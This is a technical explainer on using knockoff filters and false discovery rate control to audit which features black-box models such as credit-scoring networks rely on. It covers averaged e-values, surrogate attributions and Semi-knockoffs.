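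Ren and Barber also refine step 2 for runs in which no cut-off qualifies. Such a run uses the lowest cut-off that leaves fewer than $1/q_{\text{run}}$ features above it, instead of giving every feature an e-value of zero. This can only raise the e-values and does not affect the guarantee.

### Two examples with 100 features

Suppose an auditor tests 100 features with a final level of 0.1 and a run level of 0.05, and that no run has a large negative $W$. Each feature then gets an e-value of 100 in every run where it is selected. Twenty features are selected in every run, so their e-values average 100. One more is selected in 60% of the runs and averages 60, and another is selected in 30% and averages 30. The other features are never selected and average zero.

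| List length $k$ | Required e-value, $100/(0.1k)$ | $k$-th largest average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.0 | 100 |
| 21 | 47.6 | 60 |
| 22 | 45.5 | 30 |

The largest $k$ that qualifies is 21, so e-BH keeps the first 21 features. The twenty strong features lower the threshold for the 21st, which would not have qualified by itself.

Now suppose the auditor sets both levels to 0.1, and only ten features have any influence. In 90% of the runs the filter selects exactly these ten, again without a large negative $W$, and in the rest it selects nothing. Each of the ten therefore averages 90 points. To keep ten features, e-BH requires each to have an e-value of at least $100/(0.1 \times 10) = 100$, so it keeps none of them, although a majority vote would have kept all ten. The refinement for empty runs doesn't change this, because all ten would need the full 100 points in every run, and an empty run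 gives points to at most nine features.

Lowering the run level would not help with only ten influential features, because at 0.05 a run needs at least 20 features to select any. With more influential features it does help. Suppose there are $s$ of them, all strong enough to appear in every run. About a share $q_{\text{run}}$ of each list will be false, and the number of large negative statistics will be similar to the number of false entries. Each influential feature then averages about

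$$\frac{p\,(1 - q_{\text{run}})}{q_{\text{run}}\, s}.$$

This reaches the required $p/(qs)$ only if $q_{\text{run}} \le q/(1+q)$, which is 0.091 for $q = 0.1$. If the run level equals the final level, even perfectly consistent features can narrowly miss the threshold. Ren and Barber recommend setting the run level to half the final level. This worked well throughout their simulations, but they don't know whether it is the best choice.

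### How the averaged runs performed

Ren and Barber simulated 1,000 observations of 800 features, 80 of which affected the response through a linear model. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.5. They averaged 50 draws with a run level of 0.05 and a final level of 0.1, and compared the result with single runs at 0.1. They generated 100 datasets and repeated each method 20 times on every one, to separate variation between datasets from variation between repeats on the same dataset.

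When effects were reasonably strong, averaging found about as many influential features as a single run, and its FDR was well below both the target and that of a single run. The lists also varied much less between repetitions on the same dataset. When effects were weak, averaging lost some power. In those settings, single runs often selected particular null features that the averaged method rarely kept. A logistic model with 600 features, 50 of them influential, gave similar results, and averaging had slightly higher power when effects were strong.

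They also analysed 1,840 HIV samples, looking among 219 candidate mutations for those that affect resistance to the drug lopinavir. They averaged 100 draws. Over 50 repetitions, the averaged method selected a mean of 63.5 mutations, compared with 77.0 for single runs. With averaging, nearly every mutation was selected in almost all repetitions or almost none, whereas single runs selected many mutations only some of the time.

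Ren and Barber checked the selections against a database of known resistance mutations. The averaged method selected 63 mutations in at least half of the repetitions, and the database listed 38 of them. Single runs selected 74 mutations that often, of which 39 were listed. The single runs therefore selected 11 more mutations but only one more known one. This suggests that averaging mainly removed false discoveries, though the database is an imperfect check. If every unlisted mutation were a false discovery, 40% of the averaged list would be false, four times the target.

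### Recovering the lost power

The averaged method often has an FDR far below its target, so it could have selected more features. Lee and Ren trace this to the step $1/k \le q e_j/p$ in the e-BH proof. This step loses nothing if every null e-value is either zero or exactly at the threshold. A single knockoff run comes close to this, but averaging produces values in between. In the first example, a feature with an average of 30 takes up part of the error allowance without being selected, and one with an average of 100 has twice the evidence it needs.

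Lee and Ren's solution raises the e-values, and the FDR bound still holds exactly. If feature $j$ is null, the model of the feature distribution determines how $X_j$ varies given the other features and the response. The analyst can therefore simulate new values of $X_j$, compute the resulting e-values, and work out how far the rule for feature $j$ can be relaxed before its expected e-value grows too large. The new list always contains the original e-BH list, and in their simulations the method increased power in every setting. However, the analyst has to recompute the e-values for many simulated versions of the data, which takes a lot of computation if each one requires fitting a large model.

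*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (Sun, Cai and Zhong, 2025) proposes an alternative called the FDR Stabilizer. It runs the filter $M$ times at the full target level and ranks the features by a combined score, such as their average e-value. It then selects the top $\bar{s}$ features, where $\bar{s}$ is the average list length over the runs, rounded up. In the second example above, the average length is nine, so the Stabilizer would keep nine of the ten influential features, whereas e-BH kept none.

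In simulations by Sun and colleagues with 50 influential features, averaged e-values lost much of their power when features were strongly correlated, while the Stabilizer kept the FDR below 10% and found more of the influential features. With real tomato genotypes and 80 influential variants, the power of averaged e-values fell to zero. Sun and colleagues also found averaged e-values conservative and unstable on HIV drug resistance data. This included data on lopinavir, where Ren and Barber had found them stable. The two teams prepared the data differently and used different numbers of draws, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

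The Stabilizer does not keep the exact guarantee. Its scores need not be valid e-values, and Sun and colleagues prove FDR control only in the limit, as the number of influential features grows and the combined score almost always ranks them above the nulls. For finite samples, their bound exceeds the FDR of a single run by several terms. One of these is $1/(\kappa s)$, where $s$ is the number of influential features and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the power of a single run. With ten influential features and a power of 50%, that term alone adds 20 percentage points to the bound.

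If no feature has any influence, the rounding makes the Stabilizer return at least one false feature whenever any of its runs selects something. At a target of 0.2, a single run selects something at least 3% of the time, because five leading signs can all come out positive by chance. If 50 runs were independent, at least one would select something about 80% of the time. Runs on the same data are not independent, so the true figure will be lower, but it could still be far above the 20% target. The theorem assumes that some features do have influence, but an auditor often can't be sure of that.

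*Bringing closure to FDR control* (2025) improves e-BH while keeping the exact guarantee. It assigns every possible set $A$ of null features an e-value $E_A$ for the hypothesis that all its members are null. A list of features is acceptable if, for every $A$, the share of the list that belongs to $A$ is at most $q E_A$. When $A$ is the true set of nulls, that share is the list's false discovery proportion and $E_A$ has an expectation of at most 1, so the FDR is at most $q$.

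*Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (2025) applies this idea to averaged knockoffs. For each set of features, it counts large negative statistics only within that set, which makes the denominator smaller and the e-value larger. This doesn't change the result of a single run, but it can add selections when several runs are combined. The paper gives no shortcut for checking all the sets, of which there are about $10^{30}$ for 100 features, and recommends a simpler procedure in practice.

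### What more draws cannot remove

As the number of draws grows, each feature's average e-value settles at its expected value given the data, so the final list depends only on the data, not the random copies. How quickly this happens depends on how close the averages are to the e-BH thresholds. With 100 features and a gap of at least 10 points, Ren and Barber's bound requires about 415 draws to guarantee a 95% chance of reaching this final list. That is the worst case, and far fewer draws may be enough. But if many features are close to a threshold, a small change in their averages can add or remove all of them at once.

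Sampling error in the data remains after the runs are combined. A null feature may happen to be associated with the response in this sample, even after accounting for the other features. It can then score higher than its copy in nearly every draw, because every draw uses the same sample. Finding a feature in 100 out of 100 runs therefore does not amount to 100 independent confirmations, and a new sample of applicants or prompts could produce a different list. Neither averaging nor using simultaneous copies corrects a wrong feature model.

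## What does "no influence" mean when the response is the model's own output?

Every bound so far limits the share of null features on the list. When the response is a recorded outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted, many features can be null. In an audit, the response is $f(X)$, which the features determine completely. If $f$ is a dense neural network, in which every input feeds into the output, almost no feature is null. The FDR is then close to zero whatever the auditor selects, so the guarantee holds but gives no information about the quality of the list.

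### Why a dense network has almost no null features

When every feature except $X_j$ is fixed, the output is a function of $X_j$ alone, so it can be independent of $X_j$ only if it is constant. $X_j$ is therefore null exactly when $f(X_j, x_{-j})$ stays the same for all values $X_j$ can take alongside the other features' values, $x_{-j}$.

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) argued that knockoffs are not enough for interpreting a model's predictions, because any change to a feature in a dense network changes the output numerically. The null hypothesis is therefore false for every feature.

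Suppose the credit model is a dense network with 300 features, none of them null. An auditor who picks 50 features at random then has an FDR of zero, and so does one who uses the knockoff filter. Even if three of the 300 were null, a random list would be 1% false on average, well within a 10% target.

The knockoff filter could still return a sensible-looking list, because a feature with a minute effect scores below its knockoff copy almost as often as above it, and the filter therefore treats it much like a null. But the theorem only covers features whose effect is exactly zero, so it puts no limit on how many of the selected features have effects too small to matter.

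Drawing more knockoffs doesn't help. With simultaneous copies, the $1/(\kappa+1)$ chance of winning applies only to null features. With averaged e-values, the proof requires the null features' expected e-values to sum to at most $p$. If there are no null features, any e-values meet this condition, even if every feature's e-value is a million. Combining draws can make the list of selected features more stable, but the false discovery guarantee for that list is still vacuous.

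Knockoffs can work with a deterministic response. Candès and colleagues mention sensitivity analysis of numerical models, such as climate models, as a suitable use. However, they assume that the response depends on a small fraction of the features, or is well approximated by a function that does. If the credit model were a decision tree that used 12 of its 300 columns, the other 288 would be null, and a 10% FDR would mean that, on average, 10% of the selected columns were ones the tree did not use.

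### Why sampling the output does not create null features

Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the features alone do not determine the output. A feature is then null if changing it, with the others fixed, leaves that distribution unchanged. Sampling makes small differences in the distribution harder to detect but does not remove them.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost surely give a language model different internal states at the last token, from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, random initial weights and training by gradient descent. They also compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were the same in any model they tested.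 The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for counting two states as the same was 0.000001.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from internal states to next-token probabilities. If at least two words are plausible at some position in a prompt, replacing one with another changes those probabilities, so the word at that position is not null. The proof treats numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. Rounding could in principle make two outputs identical, but then whether a word has influence would depend on the number format.

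### Why a feature that the model uses can be null

When features are redundant, the definition fails in the opposite direction. Suppose $f$ uses only $X_1$, and $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$. Then $X_2$ determines the output, so $X_1$ adds no information and is null, although it is the only feature the model uses. A list containing only $X_1$ would have a false discovery proportion of 100%.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a similar example in which the model averages two identical features. Both features are null under conditional independence, although changing either one alone changes the output. For instance, the output is 0 at $(0, 0)$ and 1 at $(2, 0)$, but this difference does not affect conditional independence because the point $(2, 0)$ never occurs in the data. They prove that, for a deterministic and sufficiently smooth response, a feature that is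 not determined by the others is null exactly when the model's output does not depend on it.

Tables of applicants often break that condition. If a table contains debt, income and the debt-to-income ratio, all three are null, however heavily the model relies on them. The same happens when a table stores employment type as one yes-or-no column per category, because exactly one column is "yes" for each applicant and so each column follows from the others. The auditor can treat such columns as a single feature and swap them with their copies as a block. The auditor can then show that employment type matters, but not which column the model uses.

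In the first example, adding a little noise to the copy $X_2$ would make $X_1$ non-null. The definition would then match what the model does, though the filter would have little power to select $X_1$.

### Three meanings of influence in one loan model

Suppose a lender's model calculates a score from annual income and postcode. The auditor's table also contains monthly income, which is exactly a twelfth of annual income, and the applicant's race. Three reasonable definitions of influence give three different answers:

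- **The model reads the feature.** Annual income and postcode have influence.
- **The feature adds information beyond the others.** Only postcode has influence, because monthly income makes annual income redundant.
- **The feature acts through proxies.** Race can have influence although the model never reads it, because in a segregated city postcode partly reveals race.

*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the third case with redlining in housing loans. An audit that looks only for direct influence would find none from race. Removing both race and postcode would also discard legitimate information that postcode carries. The paper's method alters the other features just enough that nobody could predict race from them, then measures how much the model's accuracy falls.

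Knockoffs test the second meaning. Race is null in this example, so a correct knockoff audit would leave it off the list, but that wouldn't clear the lender of discrimination. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires the decision to be independent of race without conditioning on anything else. If approval rates differ by race because of postcode, the model violates demographic parity even though race is null given the other features.

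Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right meaning of "no influence" depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults at LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features with two versions of SHAP. One credits only features that the model uses, and the other also credits features correlated with them. They then set each applicant's top-ranked features, up to ten, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the first ranking, which would therefore be more useful to an applicant who has been refused a loan.

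In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time the second ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit among correlated genes. Other researchers recommend one version for nearly all purposes, and Sarpong and Commey cite prominent papers on both sides.

An auditor who wants to know which features the model reads can use the conditional independence null only if no feature is redundant. In that case, a dense network has almost no null features. The rest of this section considers five ways to change the response, the features or the hypothesis. Each change must preserve the coin-flip argument, which requires the signs of the null features' $W$'s to be fair and independent.

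### Recording only the decision

The auditor could record only whether the model approves or refuses each applicant. The coin-flip argument still holds, because it allows any response. A feature is then null if changing it never changes a decision, which is a weaker condition than never changing the score.

Most features of a dense network will still not be null, because a tiny effect can change the decision for an applicant close to the cut-off. Suppose that 1% of applicants score within 0.01 of the cut-off, spread evenly, and that a feature can move a score by at most 0.0001. About one applicant in 10,000 is close enough for that feature to affect the decision, which is enough to make it non-null. If all features take only a few values, there may be no applicants that close, and some features can then be null. Recording only the decision also discards information about the size of each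 effect, which usually makes influential features harder to find.

### Testing a few concepts instead of all the inputs

If the listed features don't fully determine the output, the argument about dense networks no longer applies. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) test image classifiers using the model's prediction as the response and about 20 concepts as the features. Each concept is scored by how strongly it is present in the model's internal representation of the image. For example, "stick" may be related to the prediction "dog" but add no information once the scores for "tail" and "paws" are known.

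A knockoff audit could use the same features and response, and the coin-flip argument would still hold. But a concept can be non-null without the model using it, because it may carry information about some other part of the representation that the auditor left off the list. In the loan example, dropping postcode from the table could make race non-null, although the model hasn't changed. Exact independence may still be rare, because even a trace of extra information makes a concept non-null.

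### Using the true label

The response can instead be the recorded outcome, such as whether the borrower defaulted. Features rarely determine outcomes completely, so null features are plausible, and the coin-flip argument applies as in the original method. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes how recent tests use black-box predictors to stand in for the process that generated the data. The first knockoff study of a language model's internal features also used labels as the response.

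When the response is the true outcome, the null hypothesis is about how a feature relates to that outcome in the world. Suppose postcode gives no further information about default once income is known, but the lender's model has learned to penalise certain postcodes. Postcode is null for the true outcome, so selecting it would count as a false discovery, even though an auditor would particularly want to find that the model uses it.

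Using the audited model to compute the scores doesn't solve this. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) replaces a feature's value once with a draw based on the other features and once with a draw that also uses the label, then compares a pre-trained model's losses on the two versions. If the model ignores the feature, the losses are equal and the feature cannot be selected. A feature that has no bearing on the true outcome is null even if the model uses it, and the method limits how often such features are selected. At best, the resulting list contains features that both affect the model and have a bearing on the true outcome.

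### Testing a single prediction

Burns and colleagues replace the conditional independence null with a hypothesis about a single prediction. They ask whether the model's output for one applicant would be surprising if a feature's value had been drawn from a chosen replacement distribution. If the output looks typical of such draws, the feature is null for that applicant.

The meaning of this null hypothesis depends on how the replacement values are chosen. If they come from the exact distribution of the feature given the applicant's other features, the real value is a draw from that same distribution, so the output has the same distribution with or without the replacement. Every feature is then null, whatever the model does, and every selection is a false discovery. Burns and colleagues therefore use replacements that are plausible but deliberately uninformative, such as background filled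 in over an image patch.

One of their simulations shows that a feature the model uses can still be null in this sense. They trained a network to sum the absolute values of 25 features. Each value came from a normal distribution with mean 4 in 30% of cases and mean 0 otherwise, and the replacements always had mean 0. The network used all 25 features every time, but only those drawn from the distribution with mean 4 counted as non-null.

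The coin-flip argument holds only in part. For a null feature, the real value and its replacement are interchangeable, so each is equally likely to score higher. But every feature's statistic compares the same original prediction with the prediction after that feature is changed, so the signs of different features can depend on one another. Burns and colleagues prove that the knockoff cut-off controls the FDR when the statistics are independent, but correlated features and a shared prediction generally make them dependent.

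Teneggi and Sulam define another null for single predictions, which holds when fixing a concept at its observed value, given some of the other concepts, does not change the distribution of the model's outputs. Exact replacements do not automatically make this null true. However, for a dense model, the distributions with and without the concept fixed would rarely be exactly equal, so nearly every concept could again be non-null.

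### Allowing for small effects

The most natural fix is probably to call a feature null if its effect is below some tolerance $\delta$. For example, the auditor could decide that a feature matters only if changing it moves a typical applicant's score by at least one point. Even a dense network would then have many null features, and the FDR would have a useful meaning.

The coin-flip argument fails because it requires that swapping a null feature with its copy leave the joint distribution of features, copies and response exactly unchanged. If a feature has a small effect, the swap changes the distribution slightly, and the original is then likely to beat its copy more than half the time. With enough data, it will do so almost always.

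Suppose ten features have effects above $\delta$ and 100 have effects just below it. With enough queries, all 110 will score clearly higher than their copies, and the filter will select them all. Whatever the target false discovery rate, 91% of the selected features will be false discoveries under the tolerance null.

A version of the knockoff proof would give a weaker bound on the FDR, $rq$, if each feature below the tolerance were at most $r$ times as likely to have a positive sign as a negative one, whatever the size of its $W$ and the values of the others. With $r = 3$, a target of 10% would become a bound of 30%. But no fixed $r$ works for every sample size, because the odds of a positive sign grow as the auditor collects more data.

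### How the number of queries sets a hidden tolerance

In most statistical studies, data are hard to collect, so very small effects go undetected. An auditor with access to a model can often collect a million outputs easily. With enough queries and a flexible enough learner, every non-zero effect becomes detectable, and the filter will eventually select nearly every feature of a dense network. A shorter list therefore reflects the limits of the audit as well as the model's behaviour.

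A simple case shows how these limits work. Suppose the auditor fits a surrogate, a second model that predicts $f(X)$ from the features and their copies, by ordinary linear regression. The features are Gaussian with variance 1. The difference $X_j - \tilde X_j$ is uncorrelated with all the other features and copies, so the standard error of the difference between the two coefficients is roughly

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{n s_j}}.$$

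Here $n$ is the number of queries, $1 - s_j$ is the correlation between the feature and its copy, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the surrogate misses. To beat its copy reliably, a feature needs a coefficient of at least about two standard errors. With $\sigma = 1$, this gives the following minimum effects:

| Queries | Feature uncorrelated with its copy ($s_j = 1$) | One of two features correlated at 0.99 ($s_j = 0.02$) |
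|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.028 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0028 | 0.020 |

With 10,000 queries, an effect of 0.01 is too small to detect reliably in either column. With a million, it can be detected reliably in the first column but not in the second. The hidden tolerance therefore differs between features in the same audit, and is strictest where correlation is low.

The surrogate matters too, because a better one has a smaller $\sigma$. If the audited model is itself linear, the regression can fit it perfectly, and with 300 features and their copies, 601 queries are enough to recover every coefficient exactly. Every copy gets a coefficient of zero, so every feature with a non-zero coefficient scores higher than its copy, however small its effect.

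Raskutti and colleagues describe a similar moving threshold in genomics, where researchers often ignore genes whose measured response is too weak to pass a filter. The threshold depends on the power of the underlying test and can shrink towards zero as the sample grows. In an audit, it depends on the number of queries and the choice of surrogate. Two auditors of the same dense network could both set a 10% target, and one could report 20 features and the other 200, without either list containing a false discovery.

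## Can attribution scores be used as knockoff statistics?

The knockoff filter needs a score for each feature and a score for its knockoff copy, both from a single analysis that treats the two alike. Attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot produce both scores from the audited model, because it has no inputs for the copies. In a credit model with 300 features, for example, they can score income but not its knockoff copy.

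Running the audited model a second time, with the copies in place of the features, does not help. Exchangeability gives the full set of copies the same distribution as the full set of features, so the mean absolute SHAP value of income would have the same distribution in both runs, even if income were the only feature the model used. Income's $W$ would be as likely to be negative as positive, as for a null feature.

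The auditor can avoid this problem either by training a surrogate that takes both the features and their copies as inputs, or by keeping the existing model and replacing one feature at a time with a synthetic value.

### Scoring a surrogate

In the first approach, the auditor trains a surrogate $g$ with $2p$ inputs to predict $f(X)$ from the features and their copies, then applies an attribution method to $g$. Suppose the auditor swapped one feature's column with its copy's and repeated the training and scoring. The sign-flip rule holds if this would swap the two scores and leave all the others unchanged.

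*Knockoffs for the Mass* (Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) showed that the scores need to follow this rule only in distribution. Neural networks need this relaxation because training starts from random weights, so two runs on identical data give different scores. The paper's scores included gradients and Integrated Gradients, averaged over all examples.

Small asymmetries in training can still favour the originals. A tree-fitting program might break ties in favour of the earlier column, and the originals usually come first. Or an auditor might start the surrogate from the audited model's weights and give the copies new, smaller weights. The auditor can remove both kinds of bias by choosing at random, separately for each feature, which of the two columns holds the original.

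A poor surrogate reduces power but does not invalidate the coin-flip argument. When the response was a polynomial of the features, scores from a Lasso had almost no power, because a linear model could not fit it. Scores based on replacing inputs work with any surrogate, but shuffling one column at a time can create unrealistic combinations of values, for which the surrogate's predictions may be arbitrary. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues instead swapped each feature with its copy in the trained surrogate's inputs. A variant that moves each value gradually towards its counterpart and beyond, adding up the effects along the way, had the highest power in their simulations.

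This approach takes more computation when the auditor combines several draws. With 300 features and five simultaneous copies of each, the surrogate needs 1,800 inputs. With 50 repeated draws, the auditor has to train 50 surrogates.

### How DeepPINK pairs each feature with its copy

In 2018, Lu and colleagues found that an ordinary neural network is a weak surrogate. They simulated 1,000 observations of a response that depended on ten features through a cubic function, and set the target FDR at 20%. Using the network, they found 89% of the influential features when there were 50 features in total, but none when there were 200.

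Their alternative, DeepPINK, adds a layer that joins each feature to its copy before the rest of the network receives either:

$$F_j = z_j X_j + \tilde z_j \tilde X_j.$$

The weights $z_j$ and $\tilde z_j$ start out equal, and training then adjusts them. The later layers receive only $F_j$, so they cannot treat the feature and its copy differently. If $w_j$ is the product of the later weight matrices from $F_j$ to the output, the knockoff statistic is

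$$W_j = w_j^2\,(z_j^2 - \tilde z_j^2).$$

The sign of $W_j$ therefore depends only on which of the two paired weights is larger, while the later layers affect its magnitude. In the cubic simulation, with 50 to 3,000 features, DeepPINK found at least 98% of the influential features, and its measured FDR never exceeded 13%.

### Scoring pairs of features

An auditor may also want to know which features the model uses in combination. Two features interact if the model's function cannot be written as a sum of two functions that each leave out one of the features. For example, income and debt interact in a model that outputs their product, but not in one that outputs the logarithm of that product, because this equals the logarithm of income plus the logarithm of debt.

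In *DeepROCK*, Chen, Noble and Lu (2023) combined DeepPINK's paired layer with existing interaction scores and found that the FDR exceeded the target. The scores tended to be high for any two important features, even if they did not interact. Pairs containing a knockoff copy were supposed to show how high a pair that does not interact would score, but they scored too low because copies have little importance of their own.

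The coin-flip argument does not cover this case, because it allows swaps of null features only. Both features in a false pair may influence the response separately, and swapping either with its copy then changes the joint distribution. DeepROCK corrects for this by dividing each interaction score by the geometric mean of the two individual scores:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{|s_{ij}|}{\sqrt{|s_i\, s_j|}}.$$

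*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced this division with a regression. Its method, Diamond, predicts each pair's interaction score from the two individual scores and keeps only the part that the regression cannot explain. Diamond works with many kinds of surrogate, scoring tree-based models with SHAP and neural networks with second derivatives. In simulations with ten response functions and a target FDR of 20%, it kept the FDR under control with every kind of surrogate, but only when the regression step was included.

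Both corrections aim to make the scores of false pairs and of pairs that include copies follow similar distributions, but valid knockoffs do not guarantee this. The simulations are also easier than a typical audit. Chen and colleagues drew all 30 features from a uniform distribution, apparently independently of one another. They report that Diamond still controlled the FDR with "invalid" copies, made by shuffling each column separately. But if the features are independent, shuffled columns are almost valid knockoffs, so this result does not show that Diamond would tolerate bad copies of correlated features.

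### What a surrogate's attributions explain

The attributions explain how the surrogate predicts the output, which may differ from how the audited model computes it. When Chen and colleagues applied Diamond to the records of 442 diabetes patients, they found the same top interaction with three kinds of model, between body mass index and triglyceride levels. With a transformer trained on the same data, they instead found two others, between blood pressure and high-density lipoproteins and between age and sex. An auditor who fitted these kinds of model to one credit model's output could get similarly conflicting results.

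For individual features, the null hypothesis is still about the audited model's output. Suppose the credit model uses an applicant's own income but not their household income, and the two correlate at 0.99. A surrogate trained on few queries may rely mostly on household income. Household income is null, so selecting it would be a false discovery, and the bound on false discoveries still applies. The surrogate's mistake reduces power, because the applicant's own income may not be selected.

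The auditor's findings therefore depend heavily on the surrogate. If it explains 80% of the variance in the output, the list of selected features may omit those that matter only for the remaining 20%. A dense network has almost no null features, so the auditor cannot tell from the FDR bound whether the surrogate has found the important ones. Nor can the auditor tell from a feature's selection which layers or internal units of the audited model use it.

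### Replacing one feature at a time

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, avoid the surrogate by feeding knockoffs to an existing model. They replace one feature with its knockoff, leave the others unchanged, and record how much the model's loss rises on held-out data. If the feature carries useful information, the loss should rise on average.

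They replace the knockoff cut-off with a one-sided $t$-test on the differences in loss for large samples and a Fisher exact test for small ones. This gives each feature its own p-value and a confidence interval, so there is no minimum list length. However, Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that the $t$-test is not valid here. If a feature is null, the differences and their variance both shrink towards zero as the model learns to ignore it, so the normal approximation behind the test fails.

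The average rise in loss does not satisfy the sign-flip rule that the knockoff cut-off requires of $W_j$. Suppose a model predicts $X_1 + X_2$ and its loss is the squared error. One applicant has $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ and a response of 2, and the copies are $\tilde X_1 = 0$ and $\tilde X_2 = 3$. The table shows the statistic for the first feature before and after each possible swap.

| Data | Loss as given | Loss after replacing $X_1$ with its copy | $W_1$ |
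|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First feature swapped with its copy | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second feature swapped with its copy | 4 | 1 | −3 |

Swapping the first feature reverses the sign of $W_1$, as it should. But swapping the second feature changes $W_1$ from 1 to −3, when it should leave $W_1$ unchanged. A surrogate with inputs for both copies avoids this problem because it receives the same four values before and after the swap.

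As a result, the signs of null features can depend on one another. Every statistic subtracts the same original loss. If the original predictions happen to be unusually accurate in this sample, many null features will score above their copies at once, and the auditor will see few of the negative values that would indicate false discoveries.

The problem is worse when the response is the audited model's own output. The model predicts that output perfectly, so the original loss is zero and replacing a feature cannot lower it. No $W_j$ is therefore negative. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, the filter would select every feature whose replacement changed the output, provided there were at least ten such features.

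### How Semi-knockoffs restore the symmetry

Semi-knockoffs, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also replace one feature at a time in an existing model. But the method compares two synthetic versions of the feature with each other, instead of comparing one with the original. For a continuous feature $X_j$, it works as follows:

1. Fit a regression that predicts $X_j$ from the other features.
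2. Fit a second regression that predicts $X_j$ from the other features and the response.
3. For each row of the data, build version A by taking the first regression's prediction and adding its prediction error from a randomly chosen row.
4. Build version B in the same way from the second regression, with a separate random choice of rows.
5. Insert each version into the model in place of $X_j$. The statistic $W_j$ is the average loss with version A minus the average loss with version B.
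6. Repeat this for every feature and apply the knockoff+ cut-off.

If $X_j$ is null, the response adds nothing to the second regression. The two exact regressions are then identical, so both versions come from the same procedure and each is equally likely to have the lower loss. If $X_j$ matters, the response helps the second regression predict $X_j$, so version B tends to be closer to the real value and to have the lower loss.

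The original value never enters the comparison, so the comparison is not biased towards either version even if the model has memorised its training data. The auditor can therefore use the same data for training and testing. Because the method picks rows separately for each feature, the signs of the null features are also independent once the data are fixed. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the FDR is at most $q$ if both regressions are exact. They also obtain valid p-values by comparing the two sets of losses with a sign test or a rank-based Wilcoxon test.

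The method cannot detect every kind of influence, because the regressions predict only the average of $X_j$. Suppose the response is $X_j^2$, and $X_j$ is independent of the other features and symmetric around zero. The response reveals the size of $X_j$ but not its sign, so the predicted average is zero whether or not the regression includes the response. Versions A and B then have the same distribution, even though $X_j$ completely determines the response.

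### What changes when the regressions are estimates

An auditor has to estimate both regressions, which the FDR theorem does not cover. For null features and penalised linear regressions, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that adding the response changes the coefficients by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for sample size $n$. The loss distributions for the two versions converge at the same rate. The effect of a regression error on the loss is also proportional to the model's sensitivity to the feature, which should be small if the feature is null. They conjecture from this that estimating the regressions will rarely change the sign of the loss difference.

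Chance associations could undermine this conjecture. If a null feature happens to correlate with the response in the sample, the second regression will slightly use the response, and a model trained on the same sample will slightly use the feature in the same direction. Together, these effects lower the loss for version B and push $W_j$ upwards. A penalty that shrinks the response's coefficient towards zero limits this increase.

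Reyero Lobo and colleagues ran most of their simulations with 300 observations of 50 correlated features. They compared Semi-knockoffs with the holdout randomization test, which has to set some data aside for testing. With gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, setting data aside lowered the share of variance explained from 91% to about 89%, and Semi-knockoffs found more of the influential features than the holdout test did. With a neural network, setting data aside hardly affected accuracy, and both methods found all the influential features.

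A harder simulation had 400 features and only 300 observations. Ordinary knockoffs failed to control the FDR because the estimated feature distribution was inaccurate, but Semi-knockoffs still controlled it. This result is encouraging for audits with many correlated features, although the simulation used a linear response and Gaussian features.

Averaging the comparison over five random draws per row raised power further. If the regressions are exact, averaging doesn't require e-values, because swapping versions A and B in every draw still reverses the sign of $W_j$. If the regressions are estimated, averaging over many draws removes the random part of $W_j$ but not any mismatch between the regressions, which could then determine the sign for a null feature.

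### Semi-knockoffs applied to the model's own output

The experiments used simulated outcomes and cancer diagnoses as responses. In an audit, the response could be $f(X)$, and the auditor could insert both versions into $f$ without a surrogate. A dense network would again have almost no null features.

Features that $f$ ignores then have a $W_j$ of zero, so the cut-off has no false discoveries to estimate. Any negative values must come from features that affect the output but that the regressions failed to recover. The filter would still list only features that the model uses, but the auditor could get the same assurance by checking whether changing a feature changes the output.

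When $f$ is linear, even a tiny coefficient can be easy to detect, as with a linear surrogate. The output and the other features then determine $X_j$ exactly, so an unpenalised second regression can recover the real value and version B has no loss.

Redundant features are harder to handle. The debt-to-income ratio is null if debt and income are also in the table, but a linear regression cannot reproduce it exactly from them. If the model relies on the ratio, the model's output can help the second regression predict the ratio, and the filter may then select it. This is a false discovery by the definition, even though the model uses the ratio.

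### Which scores are admissible

The sign-flip rule gives a test for any proposed score. If we swapped one feature's column with its copy's column and repeated every step that produced the scores, including any tuning, the feature's score and its copy's score should swap and all the others should stay the same, at least in distribution. A score that meets this condition is admissible. The table applies this test to three common scores.

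| Score | Computed on the audited model | Computed on a surrogate trained on features and copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Not admissible, because the copies have no inputs | Admissible if the method fills in absent features and absent copies in the same way |
| Mean absolute gradient | Not admissible, for the same reason | Admissible if each feature and its copy are on the same scale |
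| Ablation effect (the change in output when the auditor removes or replaces an input) | Not admissible, even if the replacement is the knockoff copy, because swapping another feature can change the score | Admissible if the auditor ablates features and copies in the same way |

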